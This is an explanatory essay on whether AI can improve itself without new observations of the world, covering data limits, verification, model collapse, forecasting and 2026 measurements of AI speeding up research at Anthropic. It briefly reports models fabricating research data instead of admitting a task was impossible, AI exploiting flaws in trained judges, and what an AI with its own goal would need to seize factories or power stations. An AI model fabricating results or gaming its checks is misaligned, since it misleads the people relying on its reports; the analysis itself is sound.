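
Someone or something has to observe the world to find out that a bridge has closed or how a new tyre grips real ice. New observations can correct both the records and the simulator, but they may require a journey, a laboratory or a wait until winter. Good's 1967 theorem assumes that getting such information takes no time, effort or money.

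### Limits on what more thinking can add

Sebastian Benthall argued in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) that these limits rule out an intelligence explosion through better algorithms alone. He reasoned that intelligence depends on prediction, and that an AI can improve its predictions in only four ways.

| What the AI improves | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | No calculation can be better than perfectly accurate |
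| Speed | The hardware it runs on |
| Starting assumptions | The AI has no intelligent way to choose better ones without data |
| Data | No fixed limit, but the AI has to interact with the world to get more |

Benthall concluded that a self-improving AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and could get neither by rewriting its own code. If both became harder to find as the AI improved, its growth would slow.

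The table shows where some kinds of improvement must end, but not how close today's AI is to those limits. The third row also seems too strict for AI as engineers build it. A neural network's design acts as a starting assumption about which patterns are likely, and researchers found a much better starting assumption when they replaced the LSTM with the Transformer. They needed data to compare the designs, but they could use text that people had already written.

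A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the limit on data more exact. Let $W$ be a fact about the world, $D$ the data an AI has about it, and $M$ anything the AI computes from those data alone. Write $I(W;D)$ for the amount of information, in bits, that the data carry about the fact. Then

$$I(W;M)=I(W;D)-I(W;D\mid M)\le I(W;D).$$

The subtracted term is the information the computation leaves out, and it can't be negative. Suppose a tunnel is equally likely to be open or closed, and a camera reports which it is with 80 per cent accuracy. The report carries about 0.28 bits, while certainty would take one bit. Thinking longer about that report can't supply the rest, though a second camera might.

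The inequality doesn't account for how much work it takes to use information. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so by this measure AlphaZero learned nothing new about chess from its millions of games. Likewise, a set of axioms already determines its theorems. The limit is strict for questions such as whether the tunnel is open, but it hardly matters for questions that an AI can answer by working out the consequences of what it knows.

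Some systems remain hard to predict even with excellent data. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size $e_0$ and doubles every $\tau$ days, it reaches a size $e_1$ that makes the forecast useless after

$$T=\tau\log_2\frac{e_1}{e_0}$$

days. Making the first measurement ten times as accurate adds $\tau\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 doubling times. If errors double every two days, each tenfold improvement adds about 6.6 days, whether the instruments were poor or excellent to begin with. A millionfold improvement adds only about 40 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is harder still, because errors at smaller scales grow faster, so there may be a limit that no practical improvement in measurement can pass.

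However, an AI may not need a precise forecast. It can't know whether a particular afternoon next July will be wet, but it can learn how often July afternoons are wet and plan an event that works in either case.

Experiments can also cause delays. If doctors need five years to see whether a cancer returns, an AI that designs the trial in a minute and analyses the results in a second still has to wait five years. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

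### How a better learner could need less data

People seem to learn from far fewer words than language models do. A child may hear about 100 million words before adolescence, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, which is roughly 150,000 times as many. The comparison overstates how efficiently the child learns from words, because the child also sees and touches things and inherits a brain shaped by evolution. But it suggests that current methods are far from the limit of how much can be learned from a given amount of text.

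Researchers disagree about whether data will run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers predicting that a lack of high-quality data will slow AI down, and another finding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

An AI could also choose more informative experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a fungus, and each test takes three days. Testing one compound at a time would take about 500 tests on average, or around four years. If a laboratory can mix compounds without changing their effects, it can test half of them together, then half of those that remain, and so on, and find the right one in ten tests, or 30 days.

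It can do even better by giving each compound a ten-digit binary number and making ten mixtures, one for each digit. Each mixture contains all the compounds with a 1 in that position. The laboratory can run all ten tests at once, and after three days the pattern of results identifies the compound. Good planning has cut the time from four years to three days, but the fungus still needs those three days, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than ten yes-or-no results.

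Existing data may also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found one group of medical papers reporting that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and another reporting that blood flows less easily in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which causes painfully cold fingers. The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. An AI that had read every medical paper could presumably find many more such connections. But it would also find many false ones, and doctors needed a trial to learn whether fish oil helped.

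These replies make a good case that AI could learn much faster than scientists do now, but a weaker case that it could stop observing the world. Each reduces the number of tests needed or suggests better ones, but the final check is still necessary.

### Finding an answer and checking it

An AI can learn from its own output if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

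Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. It then checks its work, accepting 90 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. It keeps 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 87 per cent of the kept answers are right, and training on them could improve the model. If it instead accepts 90 per cent of both kinds, the share of right answers stays at 60 per cent. Even a perfect check cannot help with a problem that the model never solves.

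In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues measured how much language models gained by filtering their own answers in this way. The table gives some of their results for the Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics problems, as relative gains in per cent.

| Size of model (parameters) | Quick multiple-choice check | Score after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.6 | 0.0 |
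| 1.8 billion | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 7 billion | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 14 billion | −6.1 | 1.7 |
| 72 billion | 4.6 | 2.5 |

The smallest model gained nothing from checking itself. The quick check helped the model with 7 billion parameters but harmed the one with 14 billion, while the slower check gave smaller but steadier gains. These models are now old and weak, so the results are weak evidence of how much current models could gain, but they show that a larger model is not automatically a better judge of its own work.

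*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that AI systems use to check their work, from most to least reliable.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step of a mathematical argument | It works only for claims that someone can state formally |
| Running the work | Software has to pass a set of tests | Faulty software can still pass |
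| A trained judge | A language model grades an essay | The judge makes mistakes that another AI can learn to exploit |
| Self-assessment | A model reports how confident it is | A model can be confident and wrong |

The survey describes the link between more reliable signals and stronger self-improvement as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. One experiment it covers, the Mirror Loop, tested the lowest-ranked kind of signal. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount that changed from one round to the next fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded their earlier text. When they received a single outside check in the third round, it was enough to make the changes larger again.

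Even a reliable check doesn't guarantee that a model will keep improving. In another experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, a model trained on programming problems with a genuine pass-or-fail test. Its success rate rose, but then the training process itself made it collapse, in some runs almost to zero.

AI might also learn to build better checks. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that writes programs to judge whether an AI agent has completed its task. Its checks scored 0.79 on one benchmark, where 1 means perfect agreement with the official verdicts. The best of seven other systems using the same model scored 0.73. Most of its mistakes came from rejecting correct work. For a system that learns from its own output, this is safer than accepting incorrect work, because it loses some good answers but doesn't add bad ones to the training data.

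Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel that verification is the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. He argues in Schlak (2026), *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that an AI that cannot tell whether its work is good may stop after a single loop.

### Model collapse and how to avoid it

A model can get worse if it trains on unchecked output from an earlier model. Suppose a rare word appears in one of 1,000 sentences. A model learns from those sentences and writes 1,000 new ones, which become the only training data for the next model. Even if the first model learns the word's frequency perfectly, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the new sentences contains it. Once the word disappears, no later model can recover it. The chance that it has disappeared after ten generations is about 84 per cent.

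Researchers call this loss model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output first lose the rare parts of the original data and then degenerate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that collapse is inevitable if each generation's output replaces all the real data. Larger samples only delay it, and in that proof a sample 100 times as large allows ten times as many generations before the same guaranteed loss.

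Developers can, however, keep the real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each model's output to the original data, and collapse no longer occurred. In the example, the original 1,000 sentences would stay in the training set, so the rare word could not vanish from it. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data, and reports that regularly adding new real data also prevents collapse.

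Model collapse therefore looks like a problem that careful developers can avoid, and a poor reason to expect AI progress to stop. But avoiding collapse only preserves what the original data contained. To learn more about the world, a model needs a check that brings in outside information, such as a test on a real machine. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has established how much outside information a model needs.

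### Fast progress in mathematics

Mathematics suits a self-improving AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory and a proof checker can accept or reject an argument regardless of who wrote it. An AI can therefore try an enormous number of ideas and learn from the few that work.

Some systems set their own problems. Chen and colleagues describe two, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which one copy of a model invents problems just hard enough for another copy to learn from, without any tasks written by people. The method works well where a program can verify the answers. It can still go wrong if the first copy settles on a narrow range of problems that earns rewards, leaving the other copy with nothing new to learn.

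Generating and scoring large numbers of candidate solutions has already produced new mathematics. Zitnik reports that such methods have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. One such method, FunSearch, improved a bound for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points that a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. These results are strong evidence that an AI can make discoveries without new observations when the answers follow from what it already knows. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could work out the effects of a new drug this way, because those effects do not follow from any axioms we have.

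### Forecasting real events

Forecasting is a more direct test of a world model, because nobody can check the answer until the event happens. The usual human standard is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with them. Progress was slightly faster than the institute had projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which put parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

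The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different, later questions, which weakens the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this criticism. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem in a separate contest by giving professionals and AI systems the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score of a team of the best AI systems against a team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

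| Period | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in the last two rows is too small to show that either side was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer contest, but the two studies together are strong evidence that AI has roughly caught up with expert forecasters on ordinary questions.

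The source of that skill is less clear. Half the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see a recent market price before answering them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that copying this price would score 70.9. The institute's own test models scored 68.1 with the price. Without it they scored 51.5, barely better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50 per cent. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were clearly worse than the price, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. The best AI system and the superforecasters came closest.

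Much of the information on these questions comes from people who have already studied the news and bet on the result. An AI that reads the market prices set by their bets can make excellent forecasts, but that doesn't show it could do so without those prices.

Many decisions also depend on forecasting what will happen if someone takes a particular action. A government considering a policy, for example, can never observe both what happens with it and what happens without it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these "if" questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again. This shows them clearly what the change caused, but only within the game.

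Forecasters have also done poorly at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that they have underestimated its speed every year. As one example, he says that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. He adds that some experts doubt there is a real problem with these forecasts.

### AI in the laboratory

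AI has begun to collect its own observations. *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (Chalmers, 2026) describes the Swedish university's robot scientist, which studies baker's yeast. The system combines language models with automated reasoning. It identifies open questions, proposes experiments, evaluates the results and uses them to refine its knowledge. *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (Sina, 2026) reports that a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University coordinated more than 20 types of instrument through over 11,000 steps of biological experiments.

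These laboratories can save a great deal of time that scientists would otherwise spend planning, handling samples or sleeping, but they do not make yeast grow faster. A yeast cell takes about 90 minutes to divide in good conditions, so an experiment that needs 30 divisions lasts nearly two days even if the AI plans the next one instantly. People still have to keep the equipment working, as the title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests.

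An AI must also report its observations honestly if they are to improve anyone's world model. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which seven leading models were given a research task without the data needed to complete it. All seven made up data instead of saying that the task was impossible, and they differed only in whether they admitted it. An AI that learned from such results would be training on data it had made up.

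The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber told Der Spiegel that the real leap will come when AI can act in the physical world as well as a person can. Robots that could build and run laboratories would allow many more experiments at once. This would help most when the tests are independent, as with the 1,000 compounds, and least when each experiment depends on the previous result.

### How narrow abilities could run ahead of broad ones

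An AI may not need an accurate model of the whole world to keep improving its own software. It would work mainly with computers on this task, and could often find out within minutes whether a new program runs faster, which requires very little knowledge of yeast, traffic or elections. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy.

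Let $E$ be the strength of the narrow loop, measured as an elasticity, so that algorithmic progress accelerates if $E$ is above one. For broad capabilities, it also matters whether better algorithms keep helping as much as they did. Let $q$ be the percentage change in the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities when algorithms get one per cent better. It is negative if the effect weakens, for instance because data about the physical world are scarce. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

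$$E+q>1.$$

If $E$ is 1.1 and $q$ is −0.3, algorithms improve faster and faster, but growth in broad capabilities slows down because $E + q$ is 0.8.

| Improvement in algorithms | Growth rate of algorithms, compared with the start | Growth rate of broad capabilities, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 0.63 times |
| 100 times | 1.58 times | 0.40 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 0.25 times |

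In the last row, algorithms improve twice as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities improve at a quarter of their original pace. Progress would therefore seem to be exploding to someone who looked only at AI research, but slowing to someone who looked only at hospitals.

Cunningham and colleagues expect a less sharp division. They think a narrow acceleration could also cover much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that progress there might eventually spread to harder fields. Economic growth could also produce more data for AI to learn from. But even AI research includes questions that can't be tested quickly. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals on which twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about whether the research was sound. If progress came to depend on such judgements, the narrow loop would weaken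 too.

The difference between narrow and broad progress matters more for an AI with its own final goal than for a company. A company can sell better software even if its AI knows little about biology, and it can hire people to supply what the AI lacks. To take control of factories or power stations, an AI would need long plans that worked in the physical world. If the theorem of Richens and colleagues is a fair guide, it would also need an accurate model of how those places operate. It could learn some of that from manuals and records, but to learn the rest it would need access to the places themselves or to people who know them.

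## How strong is the loop in 2026?

AI now does enough of the work at leading companies that researchers can look for the loop in real data. They can measure whether progress has sped up and estimate how much AI contributed. It is harder to find out whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding chips and staff.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed study so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment,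 but Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised the team. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that most of the team, but not all, held this view.

Part of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which also covers models it has not released. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

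| Method | Later rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The range in the first row is a 95 per cent confidence interval, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty varies can move the estimate anywhere within the range in the second row, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

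METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look weaker than they are.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The results from public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but a lasting change in the rate looks more likely when the internal models are included.

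METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they tried far more. Another researcher thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if METR is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

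Outsiders cannot check that share. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work.

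Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI's effect on its research as large but short of a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

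The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic therefore seems good, but the evidence that AI caused most of it depends largely on METR's judgement.

### Did reasoning models arrive late?

The timing has another possible explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's discussion thread that was still active in November 2026, points to an earlier change in the index. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models accounted for nearly all of the change, and Anthropic's showed no similar acceleration that year.

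Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's had sped up earlier. At both companies, scores followed a roughly straight line before the change and a steeper one after it. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. So perhaps each company got a one-time gain from the same training method, Anthropic later than OpenAI.

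This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It would also help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes every developer's models. But it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI during 2026, which METR thinks it saw in the redacted evidence. More data should help separate the two explanations. If Anthropic got a one-time gain from a new training method, its scores should stay on the present line or fall below it. If AI is making research faster and faster, the line should steepen again.

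### How much OpenAI uses its own models

OpenAI has published a figure for how much it uses AI, but not for how much faster its models improve. The share of its research compute that runs coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, which shows that its researchers now find AI much more useful. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so this one must have started at 1 per cent or less and can't keep growing at that rate. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, for example, it could grow only tenfold more.

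### Code, surveys and benchmarks

Published figures for AI's effect on research speed range from a 20 per cent slowdown to a 12-fold speedup, partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Controlled trial with experienced programmers, early 2025 | 20% slower with AI |
| Survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | about 4 times as productive |
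| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, spring 2026 | 8 times as much per day as in 2024 |
| Informal poll of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | about 12 times as fast at their own work |
| Capability scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | rising about 1.9 times as fast |

A large gain in the middle of this list can produce a small one at the end. Suppose a researcher spends four days programming an experiment and then waits six days for a training run. If AI makes the programming eight times as fast, it takes half a day, and the whole experiment takes 6.5 days instead of 10. The researcher can truthfully report an eightfold gain in programming speed, but the company gets results only about 1.5 times as fast. If the extra experiments test less promising ideas, the rate at which its models improve will rise by even less.

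Another problem with counting code is that a long program may be no more useful than a short one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the eightfold figure but says it almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. AI can also write code that nobody would have paid an engineer to write.

Staff surveys are a more direct way to measure usefulness, but people find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It criticised the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The 12-fold figure is even weaker because staff voted by adding emoji to Slack messages, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

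A controlled trial would avoid relying on people's impressions, but such trials have become hard to run. METR's first trial used data from February to June 2025, when the tools were much weaker. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many programmers refused to join the second because they did not want to work without AI for some of their tasks. Those who took part were probably the ones AI helped least, so the measured benefit would have been too low. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

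Benchmarks measure the models themselves, so they are closer to what matters for the loop, but they favour work with a clear answer that a program can grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure, partly because strong models now solve nearly every task in many tests, leaving a better model little room to score higher.

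Results also depend on the kind of task. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. They also cite some evidence that models' judgement is improving. In a comparison of how Claude models and human researchers chose the next step in AI research, the Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

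### Why a doubled pace may not last

Even if METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled, mainly because of AI, the loop could still be too weak to sustain itself. A single gain in productivity can produce a speedup that later fades.

The earlier equation for software research can show this. Let a company's research effort and software efficiency both triple every year, and let $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both be 0.5, so that $r$, the returns to software research, is 1. A new coding agent then makes research effort four times as large overnight. Progress doubles at once, because the square root of four is two. But the company now uses up the easier ideas sooner. After $t$ years, its pace compared with the old rate is

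$$\frac{2}{2-3^{-t/2}}.$$

The pace of improvement falls from 2 times the old rate to 1.4 times after one year and 1.2 times after two. The company remains ahead of where it would have been, but eventually improves no faster than before. To keep the doubled pace for the whole first year, AI would have to go from multiplying research effort by 4 to multiplying it by 12.

If progress at Anthropic has stayed at double the old rate for most of a year, AI's contribution has probably grown. Some of that growth could have come from better models, which would be the loop operating, and some from running many more copies of them on new chips. Published figures cannot separate these two causes while companies keep adding chips.

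Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps and asks what METR's findings say about each one.

1. More capable AI does more research work. Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than he did before, since a moderate rise in the index went with a large rise in AI's contribution.
2. More research work leads to more research progress. A doubled pace rules out the view that a lack of compute for experiments would block nearly all gains from extra labour, but such a limit could still appear later.
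3. More research effort produces more capable AI. If some of the acceleration came from new training methods and not from extra effort, then each unit of effort achieved more than he had expected.

He concludes that AI will probably take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. That difference seems right, because a company could automate its research quickly and still find that each further improvement takes too much work to keep up the acceleration.

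### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of the loop's strength in September 2026, before METR published its assessment. They multiply three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is above one:

$$r\times u\times 6.5>1.$$

Here $r$ is the returns to software research, and $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort from a model that scores one ECI point higher. The number 6.5 comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute. It means that doubling either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

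The estimate of $r$ assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes $r$ equal to 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes twice as much research effort as the last. To reach the threshold, the 4.5 points gained from the previous doubling must supply all of the extra effort, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

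To see how close AI has come, they look back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

$$4^{1/16}\approx1.09,$$

or about 9 per cent a point. At this rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes research about 48 per cent more productive, when the next doubling requires 100 per cent more effort. The loop has a strength of about 0.56, where 1 would sustain it.

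The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also covers only labour, but research needs compute too. If labour accounts for half of research effort in the formula, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the total, and the loop's strength falls to about 0.28.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If AI made research 1.2 times as productive over the first eight points and a further 3.3 times over the next eight, the total would still be fourfold, but each point would have added about 2 per cent at first and about 15 per cent later. The loop would then have been very weak for most of the period and would now be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

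The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of that rate, and the table shows how each would change the result if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | $r$ | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

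In the last row, the 9 per cent estimate passes the threshold. The true rate is uncertain, partly because there is little public information about the compute used to train models since 2024. Research effort may have grown more than threefold a year, especially since companies began running many coding agents. If effort grew tenfold a year as well, $r$ would be 1 again and the threshold would return to 15 per cent.

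### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

Naam links his estimate to the same model but concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Based on the 9 per cent figure, it would need to be only about 1.8 times as strong.

The model can also be used to estimate AI's contribution from spending instead of surveys. Suppose that a model one point higher on the index is worth as much to a company as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old model, a range that Cunningham and colleagues derive from older research on how far extra computing time can make up for a weaker model. Suppose also that a tenth of research spending goes on running AI researchers. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, 1 per cent more AI labour then adds about 0.1 per cent to research effort, so each one-point improvement adds 1.5 to 3 per cent. The threshold is 15 per cent,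 which makes the loop five to ten times too weak.

The figure of one tenth is only an illustration, because Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend running AI for research. But it shows how an estimate based on spending can come out so low. Even at the top of the range, AI would have to account for about half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself.

This method could underestimate AI in two ways. Like a taller robot in the apple-picking model, a better AI model may be able to do work that no number of copies of a weaker one could. And a company's budget may not yet reflect how useful its newest model is. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows how quickly such a budget can change.

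Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's assessment is the best evidence against that claim, though it covers only one company. His broader point, that keeping up the pace takes ever more resources, still holds. It is one reason a doubled pace would fade unless AI's contribution kept growing.

### Why Cotra expects a much faster one

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

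1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so algorithms alone must have caused the acceleration. They would have to be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or by 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing. She puts the gain needed by now at around 10 times.

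That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Neither number is precise, though. If algorithms had improved only 1.5 times as fast, the second step would give just a 2.25-fold gain in labour. The calculation also assumes that AI caused nearly all of the acceleration.

Cotra then says that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. To see how compounding could lead to such a short forecast, suppose the pace doubles each time AI makes a year's worth of progress at the original pace. Starting from a doubled pace, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three months, and the whole infinite series takes a year. If each doubling instead requires two years' worth of that progress, the series takes two years.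 If the pace stays at double, each year brings two years' worth of progress and there is no explosion.

METR's figures don't show which of these cases is right, because they give only a single change in speed, a doubling, which many different curves could fit. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That makes further acceleration more plausible, but Anthropic redacted the details of possible bottlenecks.

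Lifland and colleagues also changed their forecasts. Their scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research during 2027, but many of them had since come to expect this later. After METR's assessment, they calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow the work down.

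### Which inputs make the difference

The next table shows the results of putting several estimates into Cunningham and colleagues' formula. A result above 1 means that the loop can sustain its own acceleration. For comparison, the last two rows assume that the 12-fold gain also came over 16 ECI points. Anthropic's newest models are more capable than Opus 4.8, so the true number is probably larger, which would make these two results somewhat too high.

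| Estimate of AI's contribution | Loop strength if algorithms improve 3 times a year | Loop strength if they improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour takes a tenth of research spending | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Fourfold gain in labour, which counts for half of research | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Fourfold gain in all research | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 12-fold gain in labour, which counts for half of research | 0.5 | 1.1 |
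| 12-fold gain in all research | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Most of the difference between Naam and Cotra comes from the first column. AI's contribution looks small when estimated from spending, because companies have until recently spent little on running AI researchers, and large when estimated from faster progress or staff reports. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress then roughly doubles every result, moving several past the threshold.

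Naam and Cotra also ask partly different questions. Naam asks whether the loop could sustain itself with chips and staff held fixed, while Cotra asks what will happen at companies that keep adding both. A loop with a strength of 0.6 would eventually slow down on fixed chips but could still produce very fast progress at a company whose compute triples every year. Someone could therefore accept Naam's view of the loop and still expect AI to change much faster in 2027 than in 2025.

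A loop strength between about 0.3 and 1.2 seems to fit the evidence from 2026 best. The lowest estimates fit poorly with the acceleration at Anthropic, and the highest depends on an emoji poll being an accurate measure of all research. This range is too wide to tell whether the loop will fade or run away.

### Measurements that could settle it

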